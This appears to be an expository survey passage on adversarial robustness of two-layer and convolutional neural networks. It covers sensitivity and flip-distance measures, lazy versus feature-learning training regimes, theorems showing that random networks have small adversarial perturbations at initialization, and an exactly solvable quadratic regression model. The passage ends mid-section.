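# Adversarial robustness of over-parameterized neural networks from initialization to the end of training

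## What does it mean for a network to be robust, and which stages of training are compared?

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its output stays nearly the same when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. Neural networks often lack this robustness. A classifier can recognise a photograph correctly but put it in an unrelated class after its pixels change by amounts too small for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. It is small relative to the length of the input vector and chosen to alter the network's output or predicted class.

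A network starts from random weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. An over-parameterized network has more adjustable weights than the fit requires, so many settings of the weights fit those examples equally well. The functions they compute can differ greatly in how easily a perturbation of the input changes their outputs. Robustness could therefore depend on the starting point, the training method, the stopping time and the data. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, separated several of these causes by calculating robustness at initialization and under several kinds of training. Much of the vocabulary below comes from their setup.

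### A two-layer network and a change that fools it

Exact calculations mostly concern networks with a single hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ hidden units computes a weighted sum $w_j^\top x$ and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $\sigma$. The network's output $f(x)$ is the sum of the results, weighted by the output weights $z_j$. A common activation is the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$; theorists also use $\sigma(t)=t^2$ because it allows closed-form calculations. With two classes, the sign of $f(x)$ is the prediction. We call $m$ the width and $d$ the input dimension, and write $n$ for the number of training examples.

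Let $w$ be a vector with $d=10{,}000$ entries, each $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, so that its length is 1. Two ReLU units with hidden weights $w$ and $-w$ and output weights $1$ and $-1$ compute $f(x)=w^\top x$. An input with standard Gaussian coordinates has length about 100 and an output of order 1. Shifting every coordinate by 0.011 against the sign of the matching entry of $w$ lowers the output by 0.00011 per coordinate, which adds up to 1.1 over all 10,000 coordinates. If the output was 1, it falls to $-0.1$ and the predicted class flips. The perturbation has length 1.1, about one percent of the input's length. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and move the output by about 0.011.

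### Sensitivity, adversarial risk and flip distance

How far can a perturbation $v$ of length at most $r$ move the output? For a differentiable $f$ and a small $v$,

$$f(x+v)-f(x)=\nabla f(x)^\top v+\text{terms much smaller than }\|v\|.$$

The inner product is at most $\|\nabla f(x)\|\,r$, and it reaches that value when $v$ points along the gradient. To first order, then, the worst change in output is the radius times the gradient length. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives $r^2\,\mathfrak{S}(f)^2$, where

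$$\mathfrak{S}(f)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

is the sensitivity, the root mean square length of the gradient with respect to the input. A higher value means a less robust function. (Without the squaring one gets the mean gradient length, which can be smaller; a lemma in Dohmatob and Bietti's appendix runs the two together.) If the attacker faces a limit on each coordinate separately, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries takes the place of its Euclidean length.

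Adversarial risk is the expected loss when each test input moves to the worst point within radius $r$ while its correct answer $y$ stays put. For squared loss the same expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\|v\|\le r}\big(f(x+v)-y\big)^2\approx\mathbb{E}\big(|f(x)-y|+r\|\nabla f(x)\|\big)^2.$$

When the model is nearly perfect on unperturbed inputs, only the term $r^2\,\mathfrak{S}(f)^2$ is left. In the example above the sensitivity is 1, so a model with no ordinary error would have adversarial risk 1.21 at radius 1.1, which is higher than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero.

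Even the target function is sensitive to changes in its input, because any function that varies with its input has some gradient. Normalized sensitivity accounts for this by dividing the network's squared sensitivity by the target function's squared sensitivity. A value of 1 means that the network is as sensitive as the target function.

Some evidence suggests that gradients account for most adversarial vulnerability in practice. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports an empirical one-to-one relationship between average gradient norms and adversarial vulnerability.

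A more familiar measure of stability is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of points. It measures the worst case, whereas sensitivity is an average. Dohmatob and Bietti compare the two using $f(x)=\tfrac12 x^\top Bx$ for a symmetric matrix $B$, whose gradient is $Bx$. For standard Gaussian inputs, the mean of $\|Bx\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $B$, so the sensitivity is the Frobenius norm $\|B\|_F$. Over the ball of radius $\sqrt d$, where typical inputs lie, the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt d$ times the largest singular value of $B$. If $B$ is the identity matrix, both are $\sqrt d$. If instead $B=uu^\top$ for a unit vector $u$, so that $f$ responds to a single direction, the sensitivity is 1 but the Lipschitz constant is still $\sqrt d$, which is 100 in 10,000 dimensions. Only inputs that point along $u$ have gradients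 that large, and a Gaussian input practically never does. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness, but a large one may reflect points that practically never occur. Low sensitivity is a weaker assurance, since the function may still be easy to fool at rare inputs.

Raw sensitivity has a defect for classification, though. Multiply $f$ by 10 and every gradient grows tenfold, yet every predicted class is the same as before. The relevant quantity is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where $f=0$. For a linear classifier $w^\top x+b$ the shortest path runs along $w$ and has length $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. *DeepFool* (2015) turned this into an attack on nonlinear classifiers: linearize $f$ at the current point, step to the boundary of the linearized classifier, and repeat until the sign changes. The length of the first step is the flip distance,

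$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

in which any overall scale factor cancels. For more than two classes, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains, one takes the nearest of the several boundaries.

All of these formulas are first-order, so they can be inaccurate when the function is curved. Let $f(x)=\tfrac12(t^2-1)$ with $t=u^\top x$, so that the boundary lies at $t=\pm1$. At $t=2$, the formula gives a flip distance of 0.75, fairly close to the true distance of 1. At $t=0.1$, where the function is almost flat, it gives 4.95, but the true distance is 0.9. The worst change in output within radius $r$ is exactly $r|t|+r^2/2$, so at $t=1$ the first-order estimate is about 5 percent too low for $r=0.1$ and half the true value for $r=2$. Iterating, as DeepFool does, only partly corrects these errors. A shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting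 DeepFool* (2023) found that DeepFool's perturbations do not. In general, the attack gives an upper bound on the true distance.

### Two conventions that differ between papers

Papers use inputs of different lengths. Dohmatob and Bietti draw inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, which makes their length about $\sqrt d$. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used inputs of length 1 in their two-layer experiments. Dividing every input by $\sqrt d$ converts from length $\sqrt d$ to length 1. A perturbation of size 1 then becomes one of size $1/\sqrt d$, and gradients become $\sqrt d$ times longer, but the ratio of perturbation to input does not change. In 10,000 dimensions, the perturbation of length 1.1 from the example becomes one of length 0.011. A flip distance of order 1 therefore means that a network is easily fooled if inputs have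 length $\sqrt d$, but rather robust if they have length 1.

"Over-parameterized" also has two meanings. Usually it means having more parameters than are needed to fit the training data. Chizat and colleagues define this precisely as being able to reach any set of outputs near the initial one through small changes to the weights. Dohmatob and Bietti's model assumes unlimited data, so the number of parameters can't be compared with the number of examples, and they use the word to mean having more hidden units than input dimensions, $m/d>1$. A network can meet one definition but not the other. One of Chizat and colleagues' experiments had $d=100$, $m=50$ and $n=1{,}000$, which gives about 5,000 parameters for 1,000 examples but $m/d=0.5$. Dohmatob and Bietti's widest network had $d=450$ and $m=1{,}500$, so $m/d$ was above 3, but its 675,000 hidden weights could not have fitted arbitrary labels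 on the million samples used to approximate infinite data.

### From random weights to the end of training

The initial function is the function the network computes at initialization, when its weights are random. In Dohmatob and Bietti's model, the hidden weight vectors come from a Gaussian distribution and the output weights have variance $1/m$. Such a network can have adversarial examples even before training.

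The mildest form of training, the random features model, leaves the hidden weights random and adjusts only the output weights $z$. The hidden layer then supplies $m$ fixed functions $\sigma(w_j^\top x)$, so finding the best $z$ under squared loss is ordinary linear regression.

In lazy training the hidden weights do move, but so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around initialization. With $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\theta_0$ for their initial values,

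$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear in the weights but nonlinear in $x$. The initial function is a separate term, and training adds a correction to it.

Feature learning means that the hidden weights move enough to change what the hidden units respond to. Definitions vary, but according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), the agreed minimum is that the hidden activations on a given example change from their initial values.

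The meaning of "end of training" depends on the setup. With a finite training set, it often means interpolation, when the network fits every label exactly, including the noisy ones, or some time after that. With unlimited data, it means the limit that the optimizer approaches on the whole distribution. Not every run passes through all of these stages, because random features and lazy training are alternatives to feature learning, though a run can start in the lazy regime and leave it later.

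### Why the tangent kernel stays nearly fixed

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the similarity between two inputs given by the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at them, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x')$. It is large when the weight changes that raise the output at $x'$ also raise it at $x$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with half the summed squared error as the loss, the chain rule gives

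$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Each training error changes the output at $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K$. If $K$ stays constant, the output follows a linear equation with an explicit solution.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, $K$ converges to a non-random kernel at initialization and stays constant over a fixed stretch of training, provided the accumulated training signal stays bounded. The proof assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, although they thought this assumption was probably unnecessary.

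A short calculation for the two-layer network shows why. Suppose the sum has a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front, the weights and the hidden sums $w_j^\top x$ are of order 1, and training has to change the output by about 1. If each of the $m$ units shifts its term by $\delta$ in the needed direction, the output changes by $m\delta/\sqrt m=\sqrt m\,\delta$, so $\delta=1/\sqrt m$ is enough. At a width of 10,000, that is a shift of 0.01 per unit. The kernel is an average over units of terms of order 1, each of which changes by about one percent, so the kernel also changes by about one percent, even though the output changes by about 1. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) similarly estimates that the kernel is of order 1 and that its rate of change goes to zero as the width grows.

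Now replace $1/\sqrt m$ by $1/m$. The output changes by $m\delta/m=\delta$, so every unit has to shift by an amount of order 1 however wide the network is, and the features change. Width by itself doesn't make training lazy; width together with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling does. Simon and colleagues describe it as now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. (Where the factor sits matters as well. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that if one builds the scaling into the random weights instead of writing it in front, the initial kernel grows without limit as the width increases.)

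### What decides between lazy training and feature learning

Chizat and colleagues, who gave lazy training its name, showed that the effect isn't specific to wide networks. For squared loss, training is lazy when

$$\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2}\ll1,$$

where $f_0$ is the initial output and $D$ and $D^2$ are first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. The condition compares the error still to be removed, times the curvature, with the squared slope. If the ratio is small, the weights can remove the error before the slope has had time to change. This is a sufficient condition, and lazy training can occur without it.

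For example, consider the one-weight model $f=\alpha(w^2-1)$, which starts at $w=1$ with output 0 and has a target of 1. With $\alpha=1$, the ratio is 0.5. The weight has to reach 1.414, where the slope is 41 percent larger than at the start, while the linear approximation gives a weight of 1.5. With $\alpha=100$, the ratio is 0.005, the weight moves to about 1.005, the slope changes by half a percent, and the linear approximation is almost exact. In general, if the initial output is zero, weight movement shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

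Increasing the initial weights has the same effect as increasing $\alpha$. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the output by 100, just as setting $\alpha=100$ would. The initial output must stay bounded, or the error that training has to remove grows with the scale and cancels the benefit of the larger scale. Chizat and colleagues paired each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight, so that the network's initial output is exactly zero.

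They then trained such networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. The hidden units moved and lined up with the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when they were large. Training loss came close to zero in both cases, but in 100 dimensions the test loss increased with the scale of the initial weights. The experiment did not test robustness, but it shows that two networks of the same shape can fit the same data and still compute quite different functions purely because their initial weights differ in scale.

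How far lazy theory applies to practical networks is a fair worry. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary training of two widened image networks with training at $\alpha=10^7$:

| Network | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, widened | 91.0% | 56.7% |

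The lazy versions reached only 61.0 and 55.0 percent accuracy on the training set. Over-parameterization should have allowed a perfect fit, but the linearized problem was too badly conditioned for training to reach it. A theorem about lazy networks at the end of training may therefore describe a point that real lazy networks don't reach. However, Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models happens close to the linearized regime, so the theory may still have practical applications.

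*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied a single richness parameter and found a transition region between the two regimes. Below this region, the features changed very little and training was effectively lazy. In the analysis of *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), the boundary between the regimes depends separately on each layer's initial scale, and feature learning generally occurs when the second layer starts larger than the first.

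Feature learning comes in several kinds. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, varied the same scale parameter and tracked how the hidden activations for each class were arranged. They found distinct stages within single training runs, and different learning strategies at different degrees of richness. Networks that learn features can therefore differ in which features they learn, and their gradients depend on those features.

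## Why does an untrained network already have adversarial examples?

A small, well-aimed change to the input usually flips the sign of a network's output even before training, when the weights are random. The simplest case is a random linear function $f(x)=w^\top x$, where each of the $d$ entries of $w$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For any fixed input $x$ of length $\sqrt d$, the output is Gaussian with variance 1, so it is of order 1. The gradient is $w$, whose length is very close to 1 when $d$ is large. The smallest change that flips the sign therefore also has length of order 1, although the input has length $\sqrt d$.

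In the earlier example, with $d=10{,}000$ and an input of length 100, the output lies between $-0.67$ and $0.67$ for half of all random $w$ and between $-2$ and $2$ for about 95 percent of them. The median flip distance is therefore 0.67 percent of the input's length, and a step of 2 percent in the direction that pushes the output toward the opposite sign is enough to flip it for about 95 percent of all random $w$.

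The output equals the length of $w$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. In 10,000 dimensions, two independent directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.01, so an input of length 100 produces an output of around 1. The perturbation points exactly along $w$, so its cosine is 1 and it needs a length of only 1 to change the output by the same amount. The variance of the weights doesn't affect the flip distance because it cancels.

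Much smaller steps rarely work. A step of length 0.01 can flip the sign only if the output is below 0.01 in absolute value, which happens for about 0.8 percent of random $w$. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses this linear case to explain why a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is essentially the smallest one can hope to prove.

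### The proof for a two-layer network

A network with a hidden layer is not linear, so its gradient at $x$ might tell us little about its output a short distance away. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that the gradient is nevertheless a good guide. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x),$$

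where the hidden weights $w_j$ have the same distribution as $w$ above, each output weight $z_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $x$ has length $\sqrt d$. The proof bounds the output, bounds the gradient from below, and then shows that the gradient hardly changes along the step.

The output is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs, each of order $1/\sqrt m$. The terms mostly cancel, so the total is of order 1. For a wide ReLU network, the variance is 1/2, so a typical output has magnitude about 0.7.

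The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,w_j.$$

The gradient's length is harder to bound because the factor $\sigma'(w_j^\top x)$ depends on the same $w_j$ that it multiplies. Bubeck and colleagues split each $w_j$ into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to $x$. The part along $x$ determines the factor, and the perpendicular part is independent of it because perpendicular projections of a Gaussian vector are independent. Once the factors are fixed, the perpendicular part of the gradient is therefore a Gaussian vector in $d-1$ dimensions, with length very close to the root mean square of the factors. For the ReLU, about half of the factors are 1 and the rest are 0, so this length is about 0.7. The part of the gradient along $x$ can only increase the total length. Dividing the output by the gradient length gives the same distribution of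 flip distances as for the random linear function, with a median of 0.67.

The remaining step, which is the hardest, is to show that the network behaves like a linear function. For a smooth activation, the matrix of second derivatives controls how fast the gradient changes. Along a fixed direction $u$, each hidden unit contributes a term of order $(w_j^\top u)^2\approx1/d$ with a random sign, and the sum divided by $\sqrt m$ is also of order $1/d$. But an attack can use any direction, and the number of substantially different directions grows exponentially with $d$. Allowing for the worst direction multiplies this by about $\sqrt d$, so the gradient changes at a rate of at most $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by at most roughly 0.01.

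The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and the gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues handled this case by bounding the number of units that switch. A step of length 1 changes $w_j^\top x$ by about $1/\sqrt d$, so a unit can switch only if its $w_j^\top x$ was already that close to zero. In 10,000 dimensions, such a step, taken perpendicular to $x$ and in a direction that doesn't depend on the weights, switches about 0.3 percent of the units and changes the gradient by about 8 percent of its length.

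Suppose now that the output is 0.7, the gradient has length 0.7, and the attacker takes one step of length 1.2 against the gradient. With a constant gradient, the output would fall by 0.84. If the gradient changes by at most 10 percent of its length along the way, the output still falls by at least 0.756 and ends below $-0.05$, so a single step flips its sign. The function may still be nonlinear and very complicated over distances comparable to $\sqrt d$, but an attack doesn't need to go that far.

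For ReLU networks, the attacker does not need to compute the gradient at $x$. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a step along $\sum_j z_jw_j$, which is the same direction for every input, would also work. The output changes by about 0.5 per unit length in this direction, compared with 0.7 along the gradient, so the step has to be about 1.4 times as long. The attacker still needs the sign of the output to know which way to go. This shared direction may be a simple model of the "universal" perturbations found in practice, where one change to the input fools a classifier on many images.

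Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks numerically, with 100 random initializations and 100 inputs for each. The length of the gradient and the smallest multiple of it that flipped the output's sign both stayed roughly constant as $d$ and $m$ varied. With one hidden layer and both $d$ and $m$ above 50, they flipped the sign for every input. This success rate is weak evidence of small adversarial perturbations, because they allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which at $d=50$ can be longer than the input, whose length is 7. The roughly constant step size is more informative, because the input's length grows with $d$ and the perturbation becomes smaller relative to the input.

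### Which widths, depths and activations allow the proof?

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*, for ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. When a random matrix maps many dimensions to few, the image of the unit ball contains a ball of constant radius, even if a large share of the matrix's columns are deleted. Inactive ReLU units have the same effect as deleting columns. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length stays above a fixed constant throughout a ball around $x$.

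This argument controls the length of the gradient but not its direction, so a single straight step could enter a region where the gradient points in a different direction. Daniely and Schacham's attack therefore follows the gradient in many small steps, over a total distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors.

The paper also includes a small experiment on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with each image rescaled as a vector to length 28. Networks of depth 2 to 8 learned to separate even from odd digits, and gradient descent on the input then flipped most of their predictions within a distance of a few units. These networks were trained and had hidden layers of equal width, and the theorem covers neither case, so the agreement is suggestive at most.

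Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers need not become narrower. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for two-layer networks, except for a small range of widths near $d$ for the ReLU and widths that grow exponentially with $d$. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, and their conditions also cover widths near $d$. They wrote the change in the gradient as a sum of the effects of the units that switch in each layer, with one term per layer. The size of a term depends on the narrowest layer before it, the bottleneck. A small ball of inputs around $x$ can't have more dimensions after the bottleneck than the bottleneck has units, so the proof involves far fewer directions in later layers. The constants get worse with depth, and the result can't hold for unlimited depth,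 because a sufficiently deep and wide random ReLU network computes an almost constant function.

Earlier proofs still required an upper limit on width, which left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust than less wide ones. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that they are not. Montanari and Wu noticed that earlier proofs established that the function was nearly linear in every direction around $x$, although an attack needs this only along the gradient.

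Working on that line alone is difficult because its direction depends on the weights. Montanari and Wu dealt with this by conditioning. The output and gradient at $x$ depend on the hidden weight matrix only through a few of its projections, and everything perpendicular to those projections is still random and independent of them. This lets them work out the joint distribution of the outputs at the two ends of the step. It also shows that the part of the gradient along $x$ has length of order $1/\sqrt d$ and the rest has length of order 1, so in 10,000 dimensions the gradient is almost perpendicular to the input.

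| Result | Layers | Widths | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two | Smooth: less than exponential in $d$. ReLU: from about $d\log^2 d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | Smooth or ReLU | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number | Narrowest layer, input included, above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One gradient step |
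| Montanari and Wu | Two or more | No upper limit, but the width must grow | Very general | One gradient step |

For two layers, "very general" means a continuous, non-constant activation whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. The theorem guarantees that the success probability tends to 1 but doesn't give a rate, although Montanari and Wu give one for activations with a bounded slope. For such general activations, the scale of the inputs also matters. With $\sigma(t)=\max(t-1,0)$ and inputs much shorter than $\sqrt d$, almost no hidden sum reaches 1, so the output is zero and stays zero under a small perturbation.

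For ReLU networks without biases, the probability that adversarial examples exist at initialization approaches 1 only if the width grows. With three hidden units, all three output weights have the same sign with probability 1/4, in which case the output never changes sign and the network has no adversarial examples. With ten units, the probability that all the output weights have the same sign is about 0.2 percent.

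### How do gradients grow with the input dimension?

So far we have limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If the limit applies to each coordinate instead, the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that at initialization this sum grows as $\sqrt d$ for many standard architectures, whatever their layout.

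The random linear function has $d$ weights with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so the sum of their absolute values is about $0.8\sqrt d$. This sum is about 44 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, and about 310 for one of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528. To move the output by 1, an attacker has to shift every coordinate by about 0.023 in the small image but only 0.003 in the large one. The sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ rather than $d$ because standard initialization makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs increases.

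These results describe the gradient at a typical or fixed input. The Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all inputs and could be far larger, as in the earlier quadratic example, but for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer it is of the same order. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor, for almost any width and any distribution of biases. The bounds are of order $\sqrt d$ in their scaling. Converting to the usual initialization multiplies them by $1/\sqrt d$, so the Lipschitz constant is then of order 1, like the typical gradient.

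The upper bound also means that an attacker must move the input by a distance of order 1, whichever direction they choose, to bring an output of order 1 to zero. At typical inputs to these shallow networks, the best possible attack therefore improves on a single gradient step by at most a constant factor.

For deeper networks, the gap between Geuchen and colleagues' upper and lower bounds grows exponentially with depth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap for sufficiently wide networks without biases, and shows that their Lipschitz constants depend only very weakly on depth. The paper also covers perturbations that are bounded in each coordinate. For these, after conversion to the usual initialization, the Lipschitz constant grows as $\sqrt d$ at fixed depth, as in the first-order result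 above.

### Why do existence arguments fall short?

An older proof that adversarial examples exist relies on the geometry of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and a flat boundary through the centre separates two classes. An input's distance to that boundary is distributed roughly like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, so about 95 percent of inputs lie within a distance of 2. The isoperimetric inequality implies that at least as many inputs lie that close to any other boundary that divides the sphere into equal halves, however contorted it is. This is an instance of concentration of measure, the tendency of most of a high-dimensional volume to lie near any surface that cuts it into sizeable parts.

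Montanari and Wu accept this as an explanation of why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not of why they are so easy to find. Adversarial examples can be everywhere and still be hard to find. If we replace $f$ by its sign, the output is always $+1$ or $-1$. The boundary and the adversarial examples near it stay the same, but the gradient is now zero wherever it exists, so a gradient step has no effect. A random search wouldn't help much either, because a random step moves the output so little in 10,000 dimensions. The three-step proof shows which direction to move in as well as how far.

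Concentration of measure arguments also place the cause in the input distribution, since on a suitable distribution they apply to every classifier, even a perfectly correct one. The theorems for random networks place it in the network instead. They fix an input before drawing the weights, so they hold for any input distribution, even one whose classes lie far apart. Daniely and Schacham argue that the interesting tasks are those for which a robust classifier exists, since people perform them without being fooled.

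If a random network's prediction is unrelated to the label and the classes are equally common, a perturbation that flips the prediction corrects a mistake as often as it causes one. The theorems therefore prove that predictions are unstable, but not that perturbations increase error. They also require the initial function to be random. The paired hidden units that Chizat and colleagues used make the initial output exactly zero, so there is no prediction to flip. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, though later work has shown that adversarial examples also exist in lazily trained networks.

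### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so the independence that the proofs above rely on does not hold. The layer's input is a list of numbers at each position, one per channel. A colour photograph, for example, has three channels.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoided the problem by applying the isoperimetric argument to rotations. Applying the same rotation to the vector of channel values at every position changes the output in the same way as rotating the first layer's weights, and the rotated weights are as likely as the original ones. If the activation is odd, meaning $\sigma(-t)=-\sigma(t)$, as for the hyperbolic tangent, then negating the input negates the output, so the output is positive for as many rotated copies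 of the input as it is negative for. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that almost every copy is close to another whose output has the opposite sign or is zero.

With odd activations, there can be any number of later layers, of any width. A fully connected layer is a special case of a convolutional one, so the theorem also covers fully connected networks of constant width, a class in which the ReLU has counterexamples. The theorem's constants are loose. With 10,000 channels and a failure probability of 1 percent, it guarantees that a perturbation of at most 13 percent of the input's length flips the output, while 2.6 percent is enough for a random linear function. Daniely proves a similar theorem for the ReLU, but it requires a fixed depth and enough channels. Neither theorem gives a method for finding the perturbation.

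Daniely and Mehalel recovered the single gradient step for convolutional networks with smooth activations. It succeeds with probability at least 0.95. If most entries of the input are not close to zero, the perturbation has length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ counts all the coordinates of the image. Their proof follows the familiar three steps. The output is at most some constant $a$ in size and the gradient has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$ the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$, and following it for that distance moves the output by at least $4a/3$, enough to change its sign. (A slightly more technical version of the argument covers the single straight step.)

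Daniely and Mehalel also needed a bound on how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input. A Fourier transform over the positions splits the layer's large matrix into separate small blocks, and standard results on random matrices apply to each block. The theorem requires a fixed depth and a number of channels that doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next. It doesn't cover the ReLU, but they conjecture that similar ideas would work there.

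Both convolutional results need many channels in the input. Daniely's bound shrinks as the number of channels grows, but with only a few channels it exceeds the length of the input and is useless. Daniely and Mehalel require the number of channels in every layer, including the input, to exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Three colour channels don't obviously meet that condition for a large photograph, so the theorems don't yet account for random convolutional networks on ordinary images. They also don't cover transformers, whose attention layers multiply functions of the input together.

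## How do accuracy and sensitivity compare across regimes in a model that can be solved exactly?

The theorems for random networks apply only before training. To find out how training changes sensitivity, Dohmatob and Bietti studied a regression problem that can be solved exactly for several kinds of training. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues had already calculated the error of each kind of network on this problem, but not its sensitivity.

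The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the network has to learn

$$f_\star(x)=x^\top Bx+b_0,$$

where $B$ is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix without negative eigenvalues and $b_0=-\mathrm{tr}(B)$ makes the average output zero. The eigenvectors of $B$ are the directions to which the target responds, and the eigenvalues are the strengths of those responses. If $B=uu^\top$ for a unit vector $u$, the target depends only on the component of $x$ along $u$. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, it depends only on the length of $x$.

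The labels are noiseless and the data is unlimited, so a trained network's error comes entirely from the limits on which functions its kind of training can reach. The width $m$ and the input dimension $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\rho=m/d$.

With a quadratic activation, the network's output is also quadratic. After an offset removes its mean, the output is $f(x)=x^\top Gx-\mathrm{tr}(G)$. Learning the target then means approximating the matrix $B$ with $G$, and the regimes differ in which matrices $G$ they allow.

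### Why error and sensitivity add up to one

Take coordinates along the eigenvectors of $B$, which leaves the distribution of Gaussian inputs unchanged. The target becomes $\sum_i\lambda_i(x_i^2-1)$. Each term has variance $2\lambda_i^2$, and the gradient $2Bx$ is twice that of the earlier quadratic example, so

$$\mathbb{E}f_\star^2=2\|B\|_F^2,\qquad \mathfrak{S}(f_\star)^2=4\|B\|_F^2.$$

For every centred quadratic function of Gaussian inputs, the mean squared gradient is twice the variance. This applies to both the network and the target.

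The other ingredient is that each kind of training ends at the best fit within a set of functions, and that the set contains every positive multiple of each of its members. If $f$ is the best fit, then multiplying it by a number slightly above or below 1 can't reduce the error. The derivative of $\mathbb{E}(f_\star-cf)^2$ with respect to $c$ is therefore zero at $c=1$, which means that $\mathbb{E}[f(f_\star-f)]=0$. The fit and the remaining error are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add:

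$$\mathbb{E}f_\star^2=\mathbb{E}f^2+\mathbb{E}(f_\star-f)^2.$$

Geometrically, the fit is a projection of the target. Now divide by $\mathbb{E}f_\star^2$. The last term becomes the normalized error, which is 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The term before it becomes the network's variance relative to the target's. That ratio equals the normalized sensitivity, because the factor of two appears in both numerator and denominator. So

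$$\text{normalized error}+\text{normalized sensitivity}=1.$$

Dohmatob and Bietti found this sum by comparing the formulas across regimes. The projection argument explains why the sum recurs and can also be used to check the individual formulas. Since the error can't be negative, no best fit of this kind is more sensitive than the target.

### Which functions can each regime reach?

**Random features.** The random hidden weights have a covariance matrix $\Gamma$ with trace 1. Suppose first that $\Gamma=I/d$, so the weights have no preferred direction, and that $B=bI$. The target is then $b(\|x\|^2-d)$, and each feature $(w_j^\top x)^2-1$ crudely measures the input's squared length using one random direction. All the features are about equally good, so the best output weights are nearly equal.

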